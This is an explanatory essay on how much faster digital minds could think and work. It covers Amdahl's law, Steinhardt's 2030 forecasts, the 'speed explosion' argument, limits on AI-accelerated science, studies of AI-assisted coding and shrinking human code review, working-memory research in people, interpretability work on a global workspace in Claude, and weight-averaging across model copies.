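A project might take a person 100 days, 90 of them spent thinking and 10 waiting for experiments. If the thinking goes 10 times faster, it takes 9 days and the whole project takes 19. At 100 times the speed, the project takes 10.9 days, about a ninth of the original time. At 10,000 times, the thinking takes 13 minutes, but the project still takes 10 days.

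The general rule is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer often speeds up a program less than people hope. Sotala applies it to digital minds. If a fraction $f$ of the work can go $n$ times faster and the rest cannot speed up at all, the overall speedup is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + \dfrac{f}{n}}$$

In the example, $f$ is 0.9 and $n$ is 100, so $S$ is 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2. $S$ can't exceed 1/(1 − $f$), which is 10 here, however large $n$ becomes.

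| Share of the project spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times | 10,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.99 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

Once thinking is fast, shortening the wait for experiments saves far more time than thinking even faster. A machine that thought at 100 times human speed and got its experiments done in 5 days instead of 10 would finish the project 17 times sooner than a person. If the experiments still took 10 days, it could not finish that soon however fast it thought.

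Amdahl's law applies to a fixed project, but a faster thinker might change how the project is done. It could study each result more thoroughly and need fewer experiments. Sotala also cites a 1988 reply to Amdahl by the computer scientist John Gustafson, who pointed out that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. The part of the work that can't be divided stays about the same size while the rest grows. A laboratory with much more machine thinking available might therefore take as long over each round of experiments but test many more ideas.

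Extra copies of a machine help mainly in the way Gustafson's law describes, by allowing more work to be done in the same time. A thousand copies can investigate a thousand candidate drugs at once, but they can't divide up a proof in which every step depends on the one before. A single machine running a thousand times faster could do either job, investigating the drugs one after another. For the same total amount of thinking, speed is therefore more useful than extra copies, but whether it is worth choosing depends on how many copies an operator has to give up to get it.

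### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

In 2023, Jacob Steinhardt forecast how fast a large language model would process words in 2030 and how much work its copies could do. His median forecast for speed was 5 times that of a human, with a middle range of 0.5 to 20 times. He also expected the model's developer to have enough computing power for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million.

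The second number is based on running the model on the computers used to train it, and training takes an enormous amount of computation. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and the model needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ to process one token, so the same computation could have processed about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. At Steinhardt's estimate of 500 tokens a minute for human thought, that is about 3,400 years of thinking. He then projected how much more computation developers would use for training by 2030, allowing for a possible shortage of text.

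If 1.8 million copies run at 5 times human speed, they complete 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. Doing as much in that time would take about 40 million people working 40-hour weeks, nearly the entire labour force of Germany.

Steinhardt's forecast for speed came true early by his own measure. He put human thought at 500 tokens a minute, or about 380 words, and by 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were writing roughly 5 and 10 times that many. But his figure is for the clipped phrases people use when they talk to themselves. The research he relied on gives about 4,200 words a minute if those phrases are expanded into full sentences, and by that standard GPT-5.4 is slightly slower than a person. The estimates of human speed are much less certain than the figures for the models.

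Steinhardt also estimated that an operator could trade copies for speed by spreading one copy over more chips, replacing $k^3$ copies with a single copy that runs $k^2$ times faster. This would reduce the total work done per day by a factor of $k$. With $k = 5$, one copy running at 125 times human speed would replace 125 copies running at 5 times human speed.

He concluded that 360,000 agents could each do a year's work in three days. This doesn't seem to follow from his rule:

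$$\frac{1{,}800{,}000}{5^3} = 14{,}400\ \text{copies}, \qquad \frac{365\ \text{days}}{125} \approx 2.9\ \text{days per year of work}$$

The rule gives 14,400 agent-years in about three days, one twenty-fifth of the 360,000 that Steinhardt claimed. The same copies would need about 2.4 months to reach 360,000. He appears to have divided the number of copies by 5 when he should have divided the total work by 5. Still, it would be remarkable to do in three days the work 14,400 people do in a year.

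Steinhardt didn't expect anyone to get the full benefit of all this labour, because some experiments would be slow or costly and the model would be bad at some things people find easy. He also guessed that it could work for only a few human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or redirect it. If that means three eight-hour days, a copy running at 5 times human speed would need attention about every five hours, and one running at 125 times would need it about every 12 minutes. He thought mathematics would be among the fields most affected, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check the proofs.

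### The speed explosion

Some writers have argued that speed would feed on itself. Chalmers traces this "speed explosion" to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and a short version that Yudkowsky published in 1996. It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers. Once machines as capable as human designers take over the work, they double computing speed in two years. They then move to the faster computers, where two years of subjective work take only one calendar year. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three, and so on:

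$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4\ \text{years}$$

Each doubling takes half of the time left before the four-year mark, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years and speed becomes infinite at the end. Chalmers acknowledged that this is physically impossible, but he thought the argument gave some reason to expect machines to approach the physical limits.

A more serious problem is the assumption that a doubling takes two years of *thinking*. Computing speed used to double about every two calendar years, but human designers live at calendar speed, so the record can't show how much of that time went into design and how much into building factories and testing chips. Suppose that design took 18 months and the rest took 6. Faster designers shorten only the 18 months, and the time needed for doubling number $i$, counting from zero, becomes

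$$T_i = 0.5 + \frac{1.5}{2^{i}}\ \text{years}$$

Each doubling takes at least six months, so speed never becomes infinite. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, take about eight years, compared with just under four in the original argument and twenty at the human pace. In this example, the time needed to build computers slows the process but does not stop it, though Sotala suggests it might.

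The argument also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each one took twice as much work as the last, the faster designers would still need two years for each doubling.

Yudkowsky later marked his article as obsolete, and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky no longer endorses the argument from hardware trends. In 2010, Chalmers thought the main obstacle to AI was finding the right algorithms. He mentions Solomonoff's idea of a "population explosion", in which the number of artificial researchers grows rapidly. More researchers could explore more chip designs at once, but they would have to wait for the same factories to make the chips.

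### What else holds a fast thinker back

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei considers what all this would mean for science. The "powerful AI" he describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for weeks. It absorbs information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and its developer can run millions of copies. He thought models of the time already worked at about that speed, since they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. He repeated the definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

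Amodei predicts that biology would advance only about ten times faster despite the speed and the millions of copies, making 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force short of planes gains little from training another pilot, and a field of science can likewise be short of something other than intelligence.

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei lists five things that could limit what a superhuman intelligence achieves. The first is the pace of the outside world, since cells take time to grow, people take time to respond, and experiments often have to follow one another. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Third, some systems are chaotic, so small errors grow exponentially and a huge increase in computing power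 extends a forecast only slightly. Fourth, laws, institutions and habits slow things down, sometimes for good reasons. The fifth limit is the laws of physics.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by developing experiments on cells to replace slower ones on animals. He also thinks progress in biology depends heavily on a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, most of them new tools for measuring or altering living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that talent is scarcer than laboratory time. Biologists knew about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

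CRISPR is a good example of an idea that came late, but one example is little evidence of how common such cases are. Discoveries that couldn't be made until someone ran an experiment are easy to overlook, because they don't look like missed opportunities afterwards.

Amodei is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate. The difference is that each round of experiments builds on the last, and one year leaves time for very few rounds. Millions of copies can make each round bigger, but they can't speed up the biological processes that some experiments have to wait for, such as ageing in mice.

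His tenfold estimate matches the upper limit that Amdahl's law gives for a project that spends 10% of its time waiting. Much of biology probably involves more waiting than that, since he says animal experiments can take months and human trials years. His forecast therefore depends on powerful AI choosing better experiments and running many in parallel, as well as on its speed.

Other writers expect fewer limits. Chalmers thought that both speed and intelligence might go far beyond the human level in a relatively short time. Critics of Amodei's essay object that he imagines something like the best human scientists running faster, and gives no good reason why AI should stop there. In a footnote, Amodei accepts that powerful AI will probably help to build better AI, but he expects factors other than intelligence to limit the effect. The critics are right that he says little about minds well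 above the human level. Such a mind might need three experiments where a good biologist needs thirty, but it would still have to wait for those three to finish. Chalmers's argument about how fast minds could become doesn't settle how quickly they could get laboratory results.

### From faster coding to finished software

Software is a good test of how much faster work increases finished output. Programmers adopted AI early, and they don't have to wait for anything to grow. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools were of three kinds: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone. For developers who had adopted all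 three, output rose by very different amounts depending on where in the process it was counted:

| What the developer produced | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for others to check) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Some of the drop after the first row may just be because AI writes long-winded code. But the multiples keep falling in later rows, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. The elasticity measures how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other. If human effort stayed fixed, extra code would be useless at an elasticity of zero,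 and even unlimited code would raise output only by a finite amount at any value below 1.

A standard formula with this elasticity shows how severe the limit is. Let $X$ be the code, $H$ the human effort and $Y$ the output, all equal to 1 at the start, and give the two inputs equal weight for the sake of illustration:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26%. Amdahl's law is the same kind of formula with an elasticity of 0.5, and with equal weights it would allow infinite code to double output. If the estimate is right, software has a tighter bottleneck than Amdahl's law suggests.

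Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't. The extra apps may have been poor, or good ones may take longer to find an audience, and the data don't show which. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be different.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09.

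Part of that increase may have had other causes. He and colleagues compared developers' output with their own earlier output and with that of coworkers in the same month, and estimated that AI had raised it by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, the second too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They argue that the stricter methods miss gains that build up with use. They found no sign that developers had simply split their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

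Pull requests across the company tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company relieved the bottleneck mostly by automating review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also left written comments less often. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often, but He and colleagues didn't directly measure how much the extra code was worth.

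It isn't clear how far this decline in human review extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared once the analysis accounted for who had contributed the changes.

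AI companies have handed more work to their own models than most others have. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Anthropic found that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time, but people were still involved in every area Anthropic measured.

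The 26% is Claude's share of the work and doesn't measure how much faster the research is going. If that share took no time and everything else went on as before, the research would be 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The actual speedup could be higher because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower because people spend time supervising it. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI.

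Outsiders can't easily check such judgements. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the question with access to internal information in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Even people who had seen that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

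## Holding and combining more information

The speed and number of copies of a mind determine how much thinking it can do in a day, but not how much it can take into account in a single thought. A thousand fast copies may all overlook a connection that one slower mind would see because it can consider more at once.

Integration means using separate pieces of information together to make one judgement. Suppose a doctor is about to prescribe ibuprofen to a patient who takes a blood thinner and once had a stomach ulcer. The hospital has both facts on file (storage), and the doctor can call them up in seconds (access). She learned at medical school what each drug does (breadth of knowledge). She integrates this information when she realises that ibuprofen, the blood thinner and the old ulcer could together cause a dangerous bleed.

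Computers have long stored more information than people. In a book excerpt reprinted by AI Impacts, Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, roughly a hundredth of what a cheap smartphone held in 2014. Steinhardt argued in 2023 that GPT-4 probably already knew about more subjects than any living person, since it scored 86% on a set of exams ranging from law to physics. But the same model scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues.

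In a University of Queensland news item (1998), the psychologist Graeme Halford explained that overloaded operators and decision makers typically have all the knowledge and skills for the task, but struggle because of the amount of information they have to integrate in one decision.

### About four items at a time

Working memory consists of the few items a person can keep in mind and manipulate at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven. Nelson Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and that the real limit is three to five chunks. *The Magical Mystery Four* (Cowan, 2010) gives the same range for young adults.

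A chunk is a group of items that someone can treat as one because it is already familiar. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123. Most people can hold far fewer than twelve digits, but anyone who recognises the American emergency number and James Bond's code number has much less to remember. How much people can hold also depends on the material. They can recall around eight digits or nearly six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes.

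Some of this variation comes from people silently repeating the items to themselves. When experimenters prevented this, people consistently recalled about three chunks, whether a chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair, according to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*. Other experiments fit the theory less well. In one, described in *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, recall tended to get worse as the number of items rose, even when the number of chunks stayed the same. Large chunks may sometimes break into their components, and people may retrieve some chunks directly from long-term memory.

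Chunking is one reason experts can handle problems that overwhelm beginners, but it only partly removes the limit. Grouping items saves room in memory as long as the person doesn't have to consider them individually. If the doctor remembers a patient's five prescriptions as "the usual heart drugs", she has room for other facts, but she will have to think of each drug separately to notice that one of them reacts badly with ibuprofen.

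Psychologists still disagree about what causes the limit. Many think people have a fixed amount of attention, enough to keep a few items active, while others propose several specialised stores, each with its own limit (*Modelling Working Memory Capacity*). In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people lists of words and tested them on one word at random. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but their wrong answers were usually other words from the list and very rarely words that weren't on it. They remembered the words but had lost track of which went where. Oberauer concludes that working memory limits the number of temporary links a person can maintain, such as the link between a word and its position.

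If he is right, the limit applies more directly to integrating information than to storing it, and giving a mind more storage wouldn't necessarily remove the limit. A machine also has to keep track of which fact belongs to which person, drug or date.

### Halford's experiment

In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) proposed measuring mental capacity by the complexity of the relations a person can process at once. Earlier researchers had counted items instead. For example, "Anna is taller than Ben" relates two things, while "Anna prefers tea to coffee" relates three. Halford thought people could generally handle relations among four variables.

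This is hard to test, because people automatically break a big problem into small ones. *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) therefore used statistical interactions, which are hard to break up because the effect of one variable depends on the value of another.

One of their topics was cake. People might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. This is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour. If that difference between the flavours also depends on whether the cake has icing, the interaction is three-way, and describing it correctly requires considering all three variables together.

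The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading such data. Each problem paired a bar chart of invented results with an incomplete description, and the participant had to choose the wording that matched the chart. Every variable had two values, so a three-way interaction needed 2³ = 8 bars and a four-way interaction needed 2⁴ = 16.

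A four-way problem therefore involves more reading as well as more variables. To separate these effects, Halford and his colleagues compared each complex problem with a pair of simpler ones that had the same total number of bars and about the same amount of text. Two three-way problems also have 16 bars, but a participant can solve the first and forget it before starting the second.

Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones. On five-way interactions they did no better than chance. According to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press release about the experiment, they also became less confident and, after the harder problems, said things such as "I kept losing information".

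The experiment measures what a person can combine unaided and in one go. The same people could have analysed a five-way interaction with statistical software, or slowly with pencil and paper. The experiment included only 30 people, but Du and Sun (2022) later used a similar task with 86 students in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*. Each student answered two problems of each type. The charts and text stayed on the screen until the student answered, so the students didn't have to memorise them.

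| Problem | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Two two-way interactions | 92% | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 84% | 36 seconds |
| Two three-way interactions | 84% | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 72% | 65 seconds |

The percentages combine two groups that had done different warm-up exercises. Du and Sun found that the exercises affected the students' speed on four-way problems but not their accuracy. Accuracy falls by 12 percentage points between the last two rows, although the amount to read stays the same. The decline is noticeable, but it hardly shows an abrupt limit at four variables. Du and Sun did not include the five-way problems on which Halford's academics could only guess.

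In another of Du and Sun's experiments, students read statements such as "B is less than G" and put the letters in order. They scored 97% with three letters and 95% with four. This decline is much smaller, perhaps because students can place the letters one at a time without considering all the statements together. The limit on integration matters most when a problem can't be solved in steps.

Storage and integration may still share a cause. Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, propose that working memory and reasoning have related limits, one on the number of items a person can keep active and one on the number of relationships between them. People who reach these limits outside the laboratory don't necessarily notice. According to a University of Queensland news item (2005), a worker may simplify the task by leaving something out and so make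 the wrong decision. Halford's group thought this most likely under time pressure or in unusual combinations of circumstances.

### One thought at a time

People can hold about four items in mind, but they seem to do only one deliberate thing with them at a time. The best-known explanation is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. He suggested that the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work fast, in parallel and largely in isolation from one another. In his theory, information that enters a shared workspace becomes available to all the processors, so a person can talk about it, remember it and combine it with other thoughts.

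Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the evidence from neuroscience. They helped develop the version of the theory that identifies the workspace with a network of long-range neurons, so they are expert but not neutral. When a person becomes aware of an image, activity suddenly spreads and amplifies itself across much of the brain after about a quarter of a second, which they call "ignition". When an image is too brief or faint to notice, only a small wave of activity follows and soon dies away. At the threshold of awareness, the same image can produce either result.

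Because the workspace holds one representation at a time, attending to one thing can keep another out of it. In one experiment, people concentrating on something else failed to see a person in a gorilla costume. Someone who has to respond to two signals in quick succession may perceive the second signal hundreds of milliseconds late.

Zheng and Meister call the experience of taking in a whole room at a glance an illusion. People see little detail or colour more than a few degrees from the centre of their gaze, and they don't notice because they can always move their eyes to check. Dinner guests who close their eyes can usually describe surprisingly little of the table. Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer" brain, which handles rich streams of sensation and movement, from an "inner" brain, which works with the few bits needed to decide what to do.

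### From six pairs to half a trillion

Four items are few enough for a person to consider every pair of them. The number of pairs among $n$ items is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which comes to 6 for four items and about 5 × 10¹¹ for a million. At one second per pair, the million items would take almost 16,000 years. Groups of three are more numerous still, with 4 among four items and about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ among a million. Almost all these combinations are worthless, so a mind with a larger capacity would also need a way to find the few that matter.

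Language models compare items on this scale with a mechanism called attention. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token. The query represents the kind of information that would be useful at that point in the text, the key represents the kind of information the token can supply, and the value is the content it passes on. The model scores each earlier token by multiplying its key with the current query and turns the scores into weights:

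$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the query of the current token, $k_j$ is the key of token $j$, and $d$ is the length of the lists. The weights add up to 1. Token $i$ receives a blend of the values of all tokens up to and including itself, mostly from those with the highest weights.

Doubling the length of the input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take an adult more than 50 hours to read. The model makes about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons for an input of that length and repeats them in every layer, usually several times, because each layer has many "attention heads" that detect different things. The rest of the model's work grows only in proportion to the length, so with shorter inputs the quadrupling may have little effect on the total. Developers can reduce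 the computation by restricting some layers to nearby or preselected tokens, but the model then skips most of the comparisons.

A full set of comparisons still falls well short of integration. Each one yields a single number that reflects how relevant one token is to another, and it takes further processing to work out what two facts jointly imply. The model also has to find the relevant tokens among all the others. Suppose that one token has a score 10 points higher than every other token, and the other $n$ tokens are all equally irrelevant. Its weight is then

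$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + n}$$

The important token gets 96% of the weight when there are 1,000 irrelevant tokens, but only about 2% when there are a million. The model could restore the 96% by raising that token's score from 10 to about 17. Good performance is therefore still possible on long inputs, but the model has to separate relevant from irrelevant text more sharply as the input grows.

Errors also add up when an answer depends on several facts. If a model finds each fact 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will find all ten facts it needs only about 60% of the time. A test that asks a model to find one sentence hidden in a long document mainly measures access to information, so even a nearly perfect score doesn't show whether the model could combine ten sentences from different chapters.

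### A small workspace inside a large window

Recent research on the internals of a language model suggests that a million-token context window is like a long document open in front of a reader who has only a few ideas in mind at any moment. The window is therefore probably not equivalent to a working memory with a million places.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something like a global workspace in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each token, the model maintains a long list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. The researchers wanted to know which of the concepts in this list the model was ready to put into words, even if it never did. They measured how a small change at one point affects what the model produces later:

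$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

In this formula, $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first shifts the second. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, which the researchers took over many positions in 1,000 texts. Averaging picks out concepts that the model is generally ready to express and filters out those that affect its words only in one particular context. Applying the result to the model's state at any moment gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, and J-space is their name for the set of representations it finds.

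The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity at any layer, but deliberate reasoning depends on it. When the researchers had the model work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" in the J-space with "French". The model then named the franc instead of the peseta when asked for the country's currency before the euro. But it kept writing in Spanish when it continued the passage. Removing the strongest J-space contents left the model fluent but much worse at complex reasoning.

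This resembles the division in people between automatic skills and deliberate thought. The model also seems to distribute the contents of its J-space widely. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that did most to carry those contents from one token to the next. When they switched these heads off and planted a concept in the model's internal state, the model reported the concept 9% of the time, down from 54% with the heads on. Switching off the same number of random heads didn't lower the rate.

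To measure capacity, the researchers had the model read lists of 80 words and checked after each comma which of the words were among the top 25 in the J-space. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any time, and one or two in any single layer. The number stayed the same as the list got longer, with new words replacing older ones.

When all 80 words came from one category, such as animals, the lens showed nearly all of them after the model had read only a few. The model was evidently representing the category rather than each animal, and the lens displayed that one idea as many related words. When the list switched from animals to colours, the animals largely disappeared after the first colour. This looks like chunking, although the model forms the group spontaneously and fills it with words nobody gave it.

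The model could hold two concepts at once when told to, even at the same token. Like people, it had trouble holding a concept while doing multi-step arithmetic.

The six words can't be compared directly with the human four. The model wasn't memorising the list, and the words that dropped out of the J-space were still in the context window, where attention could retrieve them. A person who forgets a word on a list has no such copy to go back to. The model also has a separate set of active concepts at each token, so it can work on many parts of a long text in parallel, though each part can only draw on what came before it. Its advantage over people is mostly that it can retrieve a clause from half a million words earlier almost instantly when something in the current sentence points to it. Without such a cue, the clause may not affect the answer.

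Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token. Many important concepts need several, so the model may hold more than the lens reveals. The similarity to the brain also has limits. The model has no clearly separate processors competing to enter the workspace, and information passes through its layers in one direction, while the brain keeps its workspace active through loops.

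Dehaene and Naccache accept most of the parallels in their essay for Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In their first draft, they wrote that nobody had yet shown ignition in the model. Anthropic's researchers changed their paper partly in response to the essay. In later tests, when the evidence was ambiguous, early layers represented both possibilities and the J-space quickly settled on one. Dehaene and Naccache also think the model's true capacity is smaller than one estimate of about 25 active concepts, because several words often describe facets of the same idea.

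Nobody designed this bottleneck, which matters for the argument from absent causes. The model has no skull, no slow nerve fibres and no need to save energy as a brain does, yet it developed a small set of privileged concepts during training. One possible reason is that a shared workspace is useful. If many circuits can use the same result, the model needs to compute it only once, and keeping the contents few may help the circuits work on the same problem. If so, even a superintelligence might have such a bottleneck, perhaps a wider one. But the model also learned from text by people who reason about a few things at a time, and it may have picked up the pattern from them. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

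Bostrom expected digital minds to have larger working memories than people, which might let them grasp intuitively what people can work out only by slow calculation. Better hardware has given language models longer context windows, but that doesn't necessarily mean they can think about more things at once. Bostrom may still be right about future designs.

### Facts that nobody had put together

A model can also combine facts that aren't in its context window, because its weights store much of what it learned in training. In the currency experiment, for example, the model recognised the language of the passage, connected it with a country and recalled the country's old currency, all without writing down the steps. Changing the first step changed the answer, so the model was using that step.

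The model has a limited number of layers, so it has to retrieve the first fact early enough for a later layer to use it to find the second. If it writes the first fact down, the fact becomes part of the input, and the model can start again from the first layer. This is one reason written reasoning helps with problems that need several steps. The currency question is an easy case, since "Spain" and "peseta" appear together in many documents. Connecting two facts that no document mentions together is much harder, and those connections could lead to new discoveries.

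In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, provided the classic human example of combining information when he compared two almost unrelated sets of medical papers. One set was about Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Patients tended to have thick blood, platelets that clumped too easily and blood vessels that narrowed too readily. The other set was about fish oil. Researchers had found that eating it thinned the blood and made platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less reactive.

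Together, the papers suggest that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome. Swanson found no one who had proposed this in print. He called such cases "undiscovered public knowledge", since all the necessary facts were publicly available. A small controlled trial in 1989 supported the idea for patients with the primary form of the syndrome, but not for those whose syndrome was caused by another disease.

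The obstacle here was that specialists on Raynaud's syndrome and specialists on fish oil had no reason to read each other's work. Working memory wasn't the problem, because the argument has three short links and a person can easily follow it. A language model that has read both literatures has an advantage over every specialist, even if it can hold no more ideas at once than they can, but it still has to think of combining the two.

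Suppose a model compares every pair of papers in a set of a million, and needs 1,000 tokens of reasoning to judge whether two papers together imply anything new. At 50 tokens a second, each pair takes 20 seconds, so one copy of the model would need more than 300,000 years to check them all. A million copies could finish in about four months.

If one pair in ten million held a real discovery, there would be 50,000 discoveries to find. But if the model wrongly approved 1% of the worthless pairs, it would also report about five billion false discoveries, or 100,000 for every real one, which is far more than laboratories could test. For this kind of research, good judgement about which combinations are promising matters more than the ability to examine them all.

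Automated systems have begun to do easier versions of the task. Steinhardt mentions a 2023 system, built on GPT-3, that discovered and described several previously unknown patterns in large collections of text. Finding a pattern in a given collection is easier than finding a treatment, because the system knows where to look and can check its answer against the same texts. Steinhardt also expects future models to train on data that people can't perceive directly, such as genomes, network traffic and astronomical images, and perhaps to form concepts that people don't have. Such a model could connect facts that no human reader could, however widely they read.

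### Pooling what copies learn

Identical copies of a model can also combine what each learns, in a way that people can't. Steinhardt credits this argument to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

When a model learns from an experience, a training program calculates how much to raise or lower each weight. In two identical copies, each weight does the same job, so the change that one copy needs also makes sense in the other. If $N$ copies start with the same weights $w$ and copy $i$'s experience calls for the change $g_i$, the program can average the changes and apply the result to all of them:

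$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

Every copy then benefits from the experience of all the others. Two people can't do this, because no two brains have the same wiring, and the same change to a synapse would have a different effect in another brain. They have to put what they know into words, at around 10 bits per second. At that rate, dictating one update to a model with 175 billion weights, at 16 bits each, would take nearly 9,000 years. Most of those bits carry little useful information, so the true gap between the two methods is smaller, but still vast.

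Bostrom wrote that digital minds need a common format for what they know before they can exchange memories. He didn't expect the first uploads of human brains to be able to do this, because each would keep the individual wiring of the brain it was copied from. Copies of one AI model already share a format, as long as they don't diverge too much before combining their changes.

Steinhardt estimated how much a model could learn in this way by 2030. He had already forecast that the developer's computers could do 1.8 million years of work at human speed in the time it took to train the model. If training lasts at most 1.2 years, the same computers can run

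$$\frac{1{,}800{,}000\ \text{years of work}}{1.2\ \text{years}} = 1.5\ \text{million copies}$$

Steinhardt's second estimate starts from the number of users. In January 2023, about 13 million people used ChatGPT each day. If each received a few minutes' worth of text, the total came to about 50,000 person-days of work a day. He thought a future service could plausibly have 20 times as many users, or about 250 million, which would bring the total to a million person-days. Both estimates suggest that at least a million copies could learn in parallel at human speed. In one day they would gather a million days of experience, or about 2,700 years, which Steinhardt rounds down to 2,500.

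This would be an enormous advantage for some kinds of learning. A doctor who sees 5,000 patients a year would wait 20 years, on average, to see one with a condition that affects one in 100,000. A million copies that each saw 20 patients a day would together see 200 people with that condition every day, and every copy would learn from all of them.

But a million days lived in parallel are not the same as 2,500 years lived in sequence. Many of the experiences would be nearly identical, since a million users ask many of the same questions. Steinhardt addresses part of this problem. He notes that developers routinely average over millions of pieces of data at each step of training, and that this costs little efficiency below a certain "critical batch size". A common approximation for the number of training steps a model needs is

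$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right)$$

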